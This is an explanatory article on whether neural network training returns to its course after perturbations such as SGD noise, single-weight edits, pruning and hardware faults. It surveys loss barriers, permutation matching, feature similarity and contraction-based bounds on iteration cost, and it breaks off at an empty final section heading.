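# Recovery of neural network training from noise, weight perturbations and pruning

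## The claim that training is an optimizing system

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training usually starts with random weights and changes them a little at each of thousands or millions of steps, until the network does a task well, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text.

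Most training runs are disturbed by random data order, chip errors, or engineers deleting weights to shrink the network, yet they often still reach a good result. Under one definition of optimization, this resilience distinguishes optimizing processes from other processes. Whether training fits that definition depends on what counts as recovery, which can reasonably be defined in more than one way.

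### How training works

The loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on its data, and training lowers it. For a network that sorts images into classes, the loss is usually cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct class, averaged over the images. An image contributes 0.69 to this average if that probability is 0.5, and 0.01 if it is 0.99.

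The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. The training program moves every weight a short distance against its slope:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for all the weights at step $t$, $g_t$ for the gradient, and $\eta$ for the step size, or learning rate. Training is slow if $\eta$ is too small, but if it is too large, each step overshoots and the loss can increase.

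Computing the gradient over the whole dataset at every step would take too much computation, so the program uses a batch, a small random sample of the data. This is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. A batch gives only an approximate gradient, so two runs that start from the same weights but see their batches in a different order take different paths. Many programs also crop or mirror images at random before using them. All of this randomness together is called SGD noise.

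Most programs use past gradients as well as the latest one to choose each step. With momentum, they keep a decaying sum of gradients, $v_{t+1} = \beta v_t + g_t$, and step along $v$ instead of $g$. At $\beta = 0.9$, a common setting, a gradient keeps about half a percent of its original strength after 50 steps. Adam, also popular, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, and uses them to scale that weight's step. These stored numbers are the optimizer state. The step size also changes during training, following a schedule. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical schedule to train image classifiers, in which the step size rises over the first 2% of the run (the warm-up) and then falls linearly.

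The state of a training run includes the weights, the optimizer state and the position in the schedule. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, and a complete one includes the rest of the state as well. Restarting from the saved weights with the optimizer's running averages empty already disturbs the run a little. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network, usually on a smaller and more specific dataset. The original, longer training is then called pre-training.

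Kwok and colleagues write training as a single map $\mathcal{T}$ applied repeatedly, with $\xi_t$ standing for everything random at step $t$: the choice of batch, the random changes to the examples, and the small irregularities of the hardware.

$$\theta_{t+1} = \mathcal{T}(\theta_t;\, \xi_{t+1})$$

(With momentum, the map also takes $v$ as an input.) If an experimenter fixes every $\xi_t$ in advance, the final network depends only on the starting weights. A perturbation is then any change to the weights, gradients, data or computation of a run that would otherwise have continued unchanged. Ideally, the experimenter also does the unchanged run for comparison.

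### Flint's definition

*The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) describes both a program that solves an equation and a crew that builds a house as optimizing systems. An optimizing system tends to evolve towards a small set of states, the target set, from any starting point in a larger set, the basin of attraction, even if something perturbs it along the way. A reviewer of the essay called the part about perturbations redundant. The system is always the whole physical arrangement, which for a computation means the computer with its memory and code, not just the number being improved.

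A tree is one of Flint's examples of an optimizing system. Its target set contains every arrangement of matter in which the tree has grown to its full size, and its basin contains every arrangement with a living tree in it, including a seed in the ground. If a branch is cut off, the tree ends up a different shape but still grows to full size. Flint contrasts this with balls moving on a billiard table. If one ball is moved, they all come to rest somewhere else, and they don't tend towards any particular set of final positions.

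Flint treats robustness as a matter of degree, measured by the number of dimensions along which a system can withstand perturbation and by how large a perturbation it can withstand along each. He also classifies systems by duality, which is how clearly the thing doing the optimizing can be told apart from the thing being optimized. A robot that moves a vase is highly dual. It can cope with a vase in the wrong place, but a small change to its own circuits may stop it from working.

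### Editing a program while it runs

The case closest to neural networks is a short program in Flint's essay that finds the square root of two. It starts with an estimate of $x = 1.0$ and lowers the objective $(x^2-2)^2$ by gradient descent with a step size of 0.001. The slope at $x = 1$ is −4, so the first step raises the estimate to 1.004. Later steps keep raising it until the slope is nearly zero.

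If someone overwrites the estimate using a debugger, a tool for inspecting and altering a program while it runs, the program computes the slope at the new value and continues towards 1.41421. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if altered this way. This one may need extra steps, but, as Flint observes, it prints the same answer as before if given time to converge fully.

Flint describes the basin as every number that the computer can represent. The code he prints fits this description for many starting values, but not all. If the starting value is −1, the estimate settles at −1.41421, where the objective is just as low. If it is 0, the program stops at once because the slope there is exactly zero, although 0 is a local peak of the objective. If it is above about 22.4, each step overshoots by more than the last until the numbers overflow. Even this program of a few lines has a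 limited basin, with more than one possible endpoint inside it.

In a comment under the essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah restated the example for gradient descent on parameters $\theta$. He took the target set to be all the local minima of the loss, the points where any small move increases the loss. He wrote that the program will probably still work if someone changes $\theta$ through a debugger while it is running, but will probably break if they change any other variable.

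The part about other variables is roughly right, but there are exceptions. In the square-root program, changing the step size from 0.001 to 1 makes the estimate diverge, going from 1 to 5 and then to −455. Overwriting the variable that holds the objective has no effect, since the code never reads it again. Some variables in a network's training program fall between these two cases. When $\beta$ is 0.9, an error in the momentum sum shrinks by a tenth at every step, but it moves the weights before it disappears. Changing the labels on the training examples may leave the program still optimizing, but towards a different goal.

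Extending the argument from the toy program to a real network is harder than it looks, for two reasons. First, Flint's general treatment of gradient descent assumes a convex objective, shaped like a bowl with one bottom, which the algorithm is certain to reach given enough time. The loss of a neural network is not convex. Second, the square-root program loops until the slope is nearly zero, however long that takes, whereas a training run normally has a fixed number of steps and a step size that shrinks on a schedule, which is not extended when a perturbation comes late.

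### Three readings of "return"

Flint's definition leaves the choice of target states to whoever applies it, and whether a system qualifies can depend on that choice. For example, a tree that has lost a branch can still reach the target "a fully grown tree" but not "a tree of this exact shape". For training, Shah's choice of all local minima is possible but odd in practice, because a run would count as a success even if a perturbation left it stuck in a poor local minimum.

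Three other readings are more useful, and the evidence on perturbed training bears on them very differently.

- Return in loss: the perturbed run reaches the loss or accuracy that the unperturbed run reached.
- Return to the same region: the two endpoints, meaning the networks that the two runs finally produce, lie in one connected stretch of low loss, so that the loss stays low all along the straight line between them in weight space.
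- Return in function: the two endpoints give the same outputs, or use the same internal features, on individual inputs.

With −1 typed in, the square-root program meets the loss criterion but fails the others. The objective is zero at both endpoints but 4 halfway between them, at $x = 0$, and the printed answer has the wrong sign.

Real networks do this too. Kwok and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They made two copies of the network, altered one slightly, and trained both on identical batches with identical random crops. They chose the length of training so that the networks would reach similar performance, so the return in loss is more a condition of the experiment than a finding. Altering a single weight at the very start was enough to leave high loss on the line between the two trained networks. Earlier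 and larger alterations also went with larger differences in the features that the two networks computed in their last block of layers. The altered network therefore returns to a similar loss, like Flint's tree, but ends up in a different region, like his billiard balls.

A network can return to the same region without recovering the same function, or recover the function in a different region. Kwok and colleagues note that pairs of networks with no rise in loss on the line between them still differ somewhat in their internal features, probably because such networks can treat individual examples differently. A small network illustrates the second case. It has one input $x$ and two neurons, which compute $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, -x)$, and it outputs their sum, $|x|$. Swapping the neurons leaves the output unchanged but moves the input weights from $(1, -1)$ to $(-1, 1)$. The midpoint between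 those weights is $(0, 0)$, where the network outputs zero for every input.

### What can go wrong, and when

Perturbations of training vary greatly in size. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) tests the smallest possible edit to a stored weight, a change of one unit in the last binary digit of a 32-bit number. Pruning is near the other extreme. It sets chosen weights or whole neurons to zero, sometimes most of the network, and keeps them there.

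The timing of a perturbation matters partly because of the step-size schedule. If the step size falls linearly to zero, the sum of the remaining step sizes shrinks with the square of the time left. A perturbation that arrives with half the run remaining has a quarter of the total ahead of it, and one that arrives with a tenth remaining has a hundredth. Training therefore has less chance to repair a late perturbation, but the perturbation also has less chance to grow, so the schedule alone does not settle whether early or late perturbations are worse.

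Perturbations also differ in what they alter. A single edit to the weights leaves the data, the loss and the program unchanged, so the original endpoint is still available. Pruning removes that endpoint because the deleted weights must stay at zero, so a pruned network can at best match the old loss or behaviour with different weights. Random data order disturbs every step, which leaves no undisturbed period for recovery. A faulty chip may corrupt a gradient, and the error then persists in the optimizer state. Poor data early in a run, such as blurred images, temporarily changes the loss itself, so the run descends towards a different target during that period.

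Experimenters sometimes damage a network after training has finished, by resetting one layer to its random starting values or removing an ability the network had. If accuracy holds up with no further training, the network has tolerated the damage, but this is only weak evidence of whether training would steer back to the same endpoint. Recovery in Flint's sense requires the process to be running. If the experimenter resumes training and the network regains a lost ability much faster than it first learned it, the network probably never lost all of that ability.

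## How to tell whether a perturbed run came back

An experimenter who perturbs a run also needs to know where it would have gone without the perturbation. The usual method is to copy the network partway through training, perturb one copy, train both to the end and compare the endpoints. The comparison is harder than the copying because each of the three meanings of "return" needs its own measures.

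### Copying a network and perturbing one copy

Kwok and colleagues used this design to perturb ResNet-20. They can start from random or pre-trained weights and copy the network at any step. They scale the noise added to one copy to the size of the network's weights at random initialization, so a perturbation of size 0.01 is about 1% as large as those weights in any architecture. When they ran the procedure without noise, the two networks were exactly identical, so any difference between the endpoints after adding noise must come from the noise.

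Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues used an earlier version of this design, without perturbing the weights, in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020). They trained two copies of a network from the same starting weights with different SGD noise. This tests whether that noise changes the outcome, not whether training repairs a single disturbance.

In both versions, a late copy might look stable only because the run is nearly over. Frankle and colleagues checked this by giving late copies the full number of training steps and restarting the step-size schedule. For two image classifiers on CIFAR-10, the results were indistinguishable from those from the shorter training.

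### Loss and accuracy

The simplest comparison is between the final losses or accuracies of the two copies, which tests for return in loss. It helps to record the loss during the run as well. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, study chip errors in language model training, and they follow two numbers:

$$D_{\max} = \max_{t}\,\big[L_{\text{fault}}(t) - L_{\text{clean}}(t)\big], \qquad D_{\text{final}} = L_{\text{fault}}(T) - L_{\text{clean}}(T)$$

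Here $L(t)$ is the loss at step $t$, the maximum runs over all steps from the first error onwards, and $T$ is the last step. A large $D_{\max}$ with a tiny $D_{\text{final}}$ means the error did visible damage and training then repaired it. An error can also barely change the loss at first and still leave a lasting gap.

Another option is to measure the iteration cost, the number of extra training steps the perturbed run needs to reach the same loss as the clean run. If the clean run reaches a loss of 0.15 at step 20,000 and the perturbed run reaches it at step 21,000, the iteration cost is 1,000 steps. This works only if the perturbed run continues long enough to reach that loss.

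Loss and accuracy are averages over many examples, so equal values don't show that two networks make the same predictions. Two classifiers that are each right on 90% of images could be wrong on entirely different images.

### Distance between the weights

The L2 distance between two networks is the ordinary straight-line distance, extended to as many dimensions as there are weights:

$$\|\theta - \theta'\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (\theta_i - \theta'_i)^2}$$

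A weight distance of zero proves that two networks are identical, but any other value is hard to interpret. Consider a neuron that computes $\max(0, x)$, with an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1. Multiplying the incoming weight by 10 and dividing the outgoing weight by 10 moves the weights a distance of about 9 but leaves the output the same for every input.

Copies of a real network can also end up far apart without any obvious harm. When Frankle and colleagues copied ResNet-20 at step 2,000 of 63,000 and trained the copies on different data orders, the trained copies were more than half as far from each other as they were from the random starting weights. Every network on the straight line between the trained copies reached full test accuracy.

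Kwok and colleagues found that distance and loss barriers rise together in their small image classifiers. In the language models they fine-tuned, the two had little or no correlation, so distance is not a safe substitute for measuring the barrier.

### The barrier on the straight line

To test for return to the same region, the experimenter blends the two endpoints. For a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the blended network has the weights

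$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta'$$

so that at $\alpha = 0.5$ every weight is the average of its two values. The experimenter then measures the loss or error of the blended network at several values of $\alpha$. If it stays low all the way, the endpoints are linearly mode connected. The barrier is the amount by which it rises, and researchers calculate this in two ways.

Frankle and colleagues take the highest error on the line and subtract the mean error of the endpoints:

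$$B_{\text{mean}} = \max_{\alpha} E(\theta_\alpha) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[E(\theta) + E(\theta')\big]$$

$E$ is the share of images that the network misclassifies. They test 30 evenly spaced values of $\alpha$ and call a network stable if the barrier is below 2%, a margin that allows for noise.

Kwok and colleagues instead measure how far the loss $\ell$ rises above a straight line drawn between the two endpoint losses:

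$$B_{\text{line}} = \max_{\alpha} \big[\,\ell(\theta_\alpha) - \alpha\,\ell(\theta) - (1-\alpha)\,\ell(\theta')\,\big]$$

The loss is cross-entropy on the training data, evaluated at 11 values of $\alpha$. The formula also works for error rates, which makes loss and error easy to compare. The examples below all have endpoint errors of 8% and 12%.

| Error along the line | $B_{\text{mean}}$ | $B_{\text{line}}$ |
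|---|---|---|
| Rises evenly from 8% to 12% | 12 − 10 = 2 points | 0 points |
| Rises evenly to 30% halfway, then falls evenly to 12% | 30 − 10 = 20 points | 30 − 10 = 20 points |
| Jumps to 11.5% a tenth of the way along, then rises evenly to 12% | 12 − 10 = 2 points | 11.5 − 8.4 = 3.1 points |

The first row has no bump, but $B_{\text{mean}}$ is 2 points because one endpoint is worse than the other, so the pair just fails the 2% test. The formulas agree in the second row because the peak is halfway between the endpoints, where the line between the endpoint errors is at their mean. They also agree whenever the endpoints have equal loss. Kwok and colleagues consider the two definitions interchangeable in their experiments, where the endpoints had nearly equal loss.

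The choice between $B_{\text{mean}}$ and $B_{\text{line}}$ matters more when a perturbation leaves lasting damage. Suppose the clean run ends at 5% error, the damaged one ends at 25%, and error rises evenly along the line between their weights. $B_{\text{mean}}$ is then 10 points, even though the damaged run only failed to return in loss, which the final accuracies already show. An experimenter could easily take those 10 points to mean that the run ended up in a different region. $B_{\text{line}}$ is zero, so it is the better choice for studying recovery.

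Barriers in error are also hard to compare between tasks, because error can't rise much beyond the level of random guessing. *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity* (Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues, 2023) therefore divides the barrier by the mean accuracy of the endpoints. A barrier of 5 percentage points becomes 5.1% if the endpoints have a mean accuracy of 98%, and 12.5% if they have a mean of 40%.

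Some barriers are partly a side effect of blending. The neurons' outputs in a blended network can differ in typical size and spread from those in either endpoint, which raises the loss. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) describes a method called REPAIR that restores these statistics and greatly improves the blended network. Two laboratories could therefore report different barriers for the same pair of networks if only one applies such a correction.

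### Reordering the neurons first

Permutation symmetry can also create a barrier between networks that compute the same function. A layer of 10 neurons has 3,628,800 possible orders, and all of them give the same output if the next layer's weights are reordered to match. A perturbed run might therefore learn the original function with its neurons in a different order. To test for this, researchers reorder one endpoint's neurons to resemble the other's before measuring the barrier.

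The most common method, weight matching, uses only the weights. For a network with one hidden layer, it goes as follows:

1. Take one neuron from each network, multiply their corresponding incoming and outgoing weights together, and add up the products. The total is high if the two neurons have similar weights.
2. Repeat this for every possible pair.
3. Pair each neuron in the second network with one in the first so that the scores add up to as much as possible.
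4. Reorder the second network accordingly.

Fast algorithms exist for the third step. The order with the highest total is also the one with the smallest L2 distance between the networks.

The two versions of the $|x|$ network, with input weights $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, are the simplest example. Pairing their neurons in the existing order gives each pair a score of 0, while swapping the neurons in one copy gives each pair a score of 2. The swap makes the copies identical, which removes the barrier.

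In a deeper network, reordering the units in one layer changes the incoming weights of the next, so the best order for each layer depends on its neighbours. Finding the best combination for all layers is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Programs therefore solve one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, and may settle on a good arrangement rather than the best one.

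Weight matching also searches for the smallest distance between the weights, not the lowest barrier. For both reasons, the barrier after matching is only an upper bound on the barrier under the best possible order. If matching removes the barrier, the two networks were reordered versions of nearly the same solution. If the barrier remains, the networks may be different, or the method may have missed a suitable order. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, therefore do not treat a failed search as evidence either way. They also find that weight matching relies on large weights, which appear later in training, so a failure between two barely trained networks is even less informative.

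Weight matching did not lower the barriers in Kwok and colleagues' experiments. They point out that it at least partly lowers barriers between networks with different random starting weights, so it should have had some effect on two copies that began identical. They conclude that the copies probably learned different functions, which is a reasonable argument but not a proof.

One alternative to weight matching is activation matching, which pairs neurons that respond similarly to the same data. Another searches for the neuron order that minimizes the loss of the network halfway between the two. Crisostomi rates this one the best of the three, although it needs an extra phase of training.

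Success with one pair of networks doesn't establish a result for all of them. Crisostomi describes a conjecture that, after suitable reordering, most trained networks share a single basin with no barriers inside it. Each network would then need one order that works with all the others at once. According to Sharma and colleagues, earlier experiments had only found an order for each pair separately. They provide some first evidence for the stronger claim, as the barriers among three reordered networks fell when they made the networks wider.

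### Internal features and individual answers

Return in function needs measures that ignore the weights and look at what the network does with its inputs. One of these, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the features inside two networks. Kwok and colleagues use it on the output of the last block of layers. They feed the same 1,000 inputs to both networks and record the list of numbers that each block produces for each input. For each network they then make a table of how similar every input's list is to every other input's list. If the centred tables are $K$ and $K'$, the angular form of CKA is the angle between them:

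$$d(K, K') = \arccos\frac{\langle K, K'\rangle}{\|K\|\,\|K'\|}$$

$\langle K, K'\rangle$ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and $\|K\|$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. An angle of zero means that both networks treat the same inputs as similar, and $\pi/2$ means that the tables are uncorrelated. Reordering the neurons leaves the tables unchanged, so CKA doesn't require matching neurons between networks. Two networks with similar features may be in different regions, since one may be a reordered copy of the other.

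Similar features don't guarantee similar answers either. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) examines deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, and finds that networks with similar hidden features can compute different functions. It compares features using linear predictivity, which measures how well a linear formula can predict one network's features from another's. The score depended mostly on whether the networks also processed parts of the input that were irrelevant to the task, and much less on whether they computed the same function. CKA is a different measure and may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to treat matching features as proof of matching behaviour.

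The most direct test is to count the inputs on which the two networks give different answers. This count depends on accuracy, because two networks that are both nearly always right can disagree on only a few inputs. Frankle and colleagues compared pruned copies of ResNet-20 on 10,000 test images. At first each copy was wrong on about 11% of the images, so they could disagree on at most 2,200, and they disagreed on about 1,100, or 50% of the maximum. In a setting where the copies were linearly mode connected, the error was 8.5% and the maximum was 1,700. They disagreed on about 350 images, or 21% of the maximum, so better accuracy explains only part of the drop.

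Frankle and colleagues found that copies of an unpruned network disagreed about as often when there was no barrier between them as when the barrier was high. So a perturbed run's return to the same region is poor evidence that it has recovered the same function, at least for ordinary image classifiers.

### The noise floor

Two runs with the same settings can differ even without a perturbation, for example because a graphics processor adds numbers in a different order and the rounding changes. An experimenter can estimate this noise floor by repeating the clean run several times and taking the largest difference between any two. A perturbation has a detectable effect only if it causes a larger difference than that.

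Xia and colleagues divide each of their two loss measures by the largest matching difference between clean runs. They divide $D_{\text{final}}$ by $E_{\text{final}}$, the largest difference in final loss between any two clean runs, and $D_{\max}$ by $E_{\max}$, the largest difference between any two clean runs at the same step. A result above 1 exceeds every such difference they saw between clean runs.

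| Model | $E_{\text{final}}$ | $E_{\max}$ |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.000456 | 0.009299 |
| NanoChat-GPT-124M | 0.000389 | 0.003153 |

In SmolLM2, clean runs differ about 20 times more at some point during training than at the end. A loss increase of 0.005 caused by a fault mid-run would be well within the difference between clean runs, but the same increase at the final step would be about 11 times the difference between clean runs at that step.

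The largest difference among a few clean runs is a rough estimate of how much clean runs vary, and it can grow but never shrink as the experimenter adds more runs. Three clean runs give just three differences, and a fourth could easily differ from one of the others by more than any of these. Xia and colleagues also subtract the clean loss from the faulty one, so a faulty run that finishes with a lower loss than the clean one never counts as a deviation.

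The same procedure works for barriers, features and disagreements, but the floor depends on what the experimenter allows to vary. Kwok and colleagues fix everything, so their floor is zero and even a tiny effect is visible. Testing whether that effect is larger than what a different data order would have caused requires a floor from runs with different data orders, which can be very high. Most image classifiers that start from the same random weights but see different data orders end up with a barrier near the level of random guessing, so no perturbation at the start could raise the barrier much above the floor.

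### What a straight low-loss line establishes

A convex loss never rises above the straight line between any two of its points, so if $B_{\text{line}}$ is above zero, the two networks can't share a convex basin. A barrier of zero doesn't prove that they do, and Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that they need extra assumptions to treat it as proof.

Two networks can each be linearly connected to a third without being linearly connected to each other, so linear connectivity doesn't divide networks neatly into basins. For example, the loss $x^2y^2$ stays at zero on the straight lines from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 0)$ and from $(0, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, but it rises to 0.0625 halfway between $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. An experimenter should therefore compare the perturbed endpoint directly with the unperturbed one, not through a chain of other networks.

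Measurements on real networks suggest that their low-loss regions are close to convex. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, found that the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, nearly always has negative eigenvalues, which means that the loss curves downwards in at least one direction. This downward curvature was so slight that it appeared unimportant. Yunis also found that whether two networks can be blended without a rise in loss is only loosely related to how similar their functions are, which fits the disagreements that Frankle and colleagues counted.

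A high barrier can also be misleading. Altıntaş and colleagues trained eight-layer linear networks to recognise handwritten digits, in pairs that started from the same weights but saw different SGD noise. The test barrier was 0.06 points with plain SGD and momentum, but about 74 points with Adam, although every network was more than 90% accurate. Each of these networks is equivalent to a single matrix, the product of its eight layers. Averaging the two product matrices would give a cross-entropy no higher than the mean of the two networks' cross-entropies, because the loss of a one-layer classifier is convex. The barrier therefore comes from how each network divides its matrix among the layers, and is not evidence that the networks learned incompatible solutions.

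Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, prove that the loss barrier on the straight line between two minima can be arbitrarily large. This can happen even in a network with two weights that outputs $w_1 w_2 x$. If the correct output is $x$, the weights $(10, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 10)$ are both perfect, and a path that keeps $w_1 w_2 = 1$ connects them without any loss. The halfway point on the straight line between them is $(5.05, 5.05)$, where the output is about $25.5x$. The proof covers networks of any depth, provided that the activation function before the last layer scales in a simple way, as $\max(0, x)$ does. Under one further condition, reordering the neurons of that layer doesn't remove the barrier.

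Extreme cases like this may be rare in practice. Zhao and colleagues suggest that SGD reaches only a small part of the set of minima. They show that the barrier between pairs related by this kind of rescaling is bounded if the weights are bounded. They also prove that a straight line stays close to the minima if the curved path between the endpoints bends gently. If the endpoints are a distance $d$ apart and the path has curvature of at most $\kappa$, the line stays within roughly $\kappa d^2/8$ of the minima when $\kappa d$ is small.

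Curved paths can exist where the straight line fails, but they are too easy to find to be useful for defining a region. Researchers had already found them between image classifiers with different random starting weights. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (Yao, Zhang and Tian, 2026) reports the same for the image generator DDPM and for NanoCLIP, which matches pictures to captions. It joined only one pair of networks of each kind, and the weights of several layers did not quite reach those of the target network.

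Their algorithm builds a path by moving some layers a short way towards the other network, rescaling them, training until the loss is low again, and repeating. It therefore finds a path only if training recovers low loss after each move, which is the recovery an experimenter would be trying to test. Kwok and colleagues avoid curved paths partly because such paths may connect most or all minima. If so, a perturbed run would pass the test by reaching low loss anywhere, even if it ended far from where the original run was heading.

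## What the mathematics guarantees near one minimum

Close to a single minimum, where the loss is shaped like a bowl, we can calculate whether the training steps after a perturbation will bring the run back. The answer depends as much on the step size as on the minimum.

### One weight in a bowl

Take a network with a single weight $x$ and the loss $\tfrac12 a x^2$, which has its minimum at zero. The number $a$ is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes as $x$ moves. The slope at $x$ is $ax$, so one training step gives

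$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta a x_t = (1-\eta a)\,x_t$$

Every step multiplies the distance from the minimum by the same factor. A push dies out if that factor lies between −1 and 1, which for a bowl means that $a$ must be below $2/\eta$. With a step size of 0.1, the limit is 20:

| Curvature $a$ | Factor per step | What remains of a push of size 1 after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
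| 15 | −0.5 | 0.001 |
| 25 | −1.5 | 58 |

When the factor is negative, the weight jumps across the minimum at every step. These jumps shrink over time at a curvature of 15 and grow at 25. Halving the step size would raise the curvature limit to 40, so the weight would also recover from a push at a curvature of 25.

The same factor applies to the gap between two copies of a run. If an experimenter pushes one copy by $\delta$, the gap after $t$ steps is $(1-\eta a)^t\,\delta$, whether or not the other copy has reached the minimum. In Flint's square-root program the curvature at the answer is 16, so the step size of 0.001 is far below the limit of 0.125. Each step multiplies a small error by 0.984, so the error halves about every 43 steps. This recovery follows from the formula alone, so how much it counts as evidence of optimization is debatable.

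With many weights, the Hessian takes the place of $a$. The weights evolve separately along each of its eigenvectors, with curvature equal to the eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue is the sharpness, and it must be below $2/\eta$ for every push to die out. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a bowl that has curvatures of 20 and 1. At a step size of 0.09 the factors are −0.8 and 0.91, and the run converges. At 0.11 they are −1.2 and 0.89, so the run diverges along the first direction and converges along the second. Momentum raises the limit to $(2+2\beta)/\eta$, nearly doubling it at $\beta = 0.9$.

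A direction with no curvature has a factor of exactly 1, so a push along it neither grows nor fades. In networks with more weights than they need to fit their data, the perfect solutions usually form a connected surface with no curvature along it, instead of isolated points. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) therefore requires the distance to shrink only in the directions that lead off the surface. After a push, training then returns to the surface, but usually at a different point. The network still fits every training example but may give different answers on new inputs.

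### How many extra steps a push costs

Qiao, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *Fault Tolerance in Iterative-Convergent Machine Learning*, call training "self-correcting" and put a number on the correction. Like Kwok and colleagues, they write a training step as a function, here called $f$. In the perturbed run, something adds an error $\delta_k$ to the weights before the step:

$$y_{k+1} = f(y_k + \delta_k)$$

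The error can have any cause and any size. It might come from rounding, from a machine using outdated weights, or from reloading an old checkpoint, which returns the weights to their earlier values.

The analysis assumes contraction, meaning that from any position the perturbed run reaches, one step on average reduces the distance to the minimum $x^*$ to at most $c$ times its previous value, with $c$ between 0 and 1. Gradient descent satisfies this in a bowl that curves upwards in every direction, provided the step size is below the limit. In the example with curvatures of 20 and 1 and a step size of 0.09, $c$ is 0.91, the factor that multiplies the distance at each step along the slowest direction. A flat direction makes $c$ equal to 1, so the assumption fails.

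For a target distance $\varepsilon$, let $\kappa$ be the number of steps after which the assumption guarantees that a run is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. The clean run, starting from the weights $x_0$, has

$$\kappa_{\text{clean}} = \frac{\log\big(\|x_0-x^*\|/\varepsilon\big)}{\log(1/c)}$$

The iteration cost is the perturbed run's $\kappa$ minus this number. It therefore compares two worst cases, and it measures progress by distance in weight space instead of by loss. If the last error occurs at step $T$, the bound in their Theorem 3.2 is

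$$\text{iteration cost} \;\le\; \frac{\log\!\left(1+\dfrac{\Delta_T}{\|x_0-x^*\|}\right)}{\log(1/c)}, \qquad \Delta_T=\sum_{\ell=0}^{T} c^{-\ell}\,\mathbb{E}\|\delta_\ell\|$$

The proof applies the assumption at every step, so the new distance is at most $c$ times the sum of the old distance and the latest error. Multiplying an error at step $\ell$ by $c^{-\ell}$ gives the equivalent increase in the starting distance. For $c = 0.9$, an error of size 1 at step 50 is equivalent to starting about 194 units further away.

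Suppose that $c = 0.9$, the run starts at a distance of 10 and the target distance is 0.01. The clean run needs $\log(1000)/\log(1/0.9)$, or about 66 steps. A single push of size 1, directly away from the minimum, costs the following:

| Step of the push | Distance just before | Distance just after | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.90 | 6.90 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 1.22 | 2.22 | 5.7 |
| 35 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 15.3 |
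| 50 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 28.6 |
| 65 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 43.2 |

The push at step 50 delays the run by about 29 steps because it returns the run to the distance from the minimum that it had reached at about step 21. At step 5 the run is still so far from the minimum that one more unit of distance adds little delay. So with a constant contraction factor, a push of a given size causes a longer delay the later it comes.

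The direction of the push also matters, mainly early in the run. At step 5, a push of the same size straight towards the minimum would shorten the run by about 1.8 steps, and one at right angles would lengthen it by only about 0.1. By step 50 the run is so close to the minimum that even a push towards it overshoots by nearly a full unit.

Qiao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they perturbed logistic regression, a one-layer classifier, partway through training on handwritten digits. Random perturbations added far fewer training iterations than the bound allows, while perturbations directly away from the optimum came close to it. Resetting a random subset of the weights to their starting values added nearly as many iterations as the worst-case perturbations, probably because a reset undoes earlier progress.

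### Where the bound fails

The theorem covers only errors that eventually stop. If an error of size up to $\Delta$ arrives at every step, the distance may never fall below $\frac{c}{1-c}\Delta$, where each step removes as much distance as the next error can add. At $c = 0.9$, this is nine times the size of a single error, so reaching a target distance of 0.01 would require every error to be smaller than about 0.0011. Rounding also adds an error at every step, but a small one. In the usual 32-bit format, it changes a number by about one part in ten million.

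A large push can also carry the run into another basin. The theorem does not cover that case, which Qiao and colleagues leave to future work. Experiments are needed to find how large a push a real network can take before this happens, and the single-weight changes made by Kwok and colleagues suggest that the limit is sometimes very small.

SGD does not satisfy the contraction assumption even when the loss is a perfect bowl, because its noisy gradients keep moving the weights. The usual remedy is to shrink the step size over time. In Qiao and colleagues' sketch of this case, the effect of a push fades roughly in proportion to $1/k$, where $k$ is the step number, instead of by a constant factor per step. By step 10,000, a push at step 1,000 would have about a tenth of its original effect.

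### Using the bound to save work

Qiao and colleagues used the idea in SCAR, a checkpoint system for groups of machines that each store some of the model's weights. When a machine fails, a traditional system reloads all the weights from the last checkpoint and repeats every step since then. SCAR reloads only the lost weights and keeps the current values of the rest. No clean run would have produced this mixture of old and new weights, but it is a smaller perturbation than a full reload. If a failure destroys a random half of the weights, the expected squared size of the perturbation is half that of a full reload.

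SCAR also saves an eighth of the weights eight times as often, choosing those that have changed most since it last saved them. With both measures, recovering from the loss of half the weights took 78% to 95% fewer extra steps than with traditional recovery. Choosing the weights at random instead nearly always made recovery take more steps than saving everything at once.

The evidence comes mostly from simulated failures in small models. Only one of the four kinds of model was a neural network, a small classifier of handwritten digits. The figures therefore support the idea that smaller perturbations take less extra training to repair, but they are a poor guide to savings in large training runs today.

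### When training outgrows the safe zone

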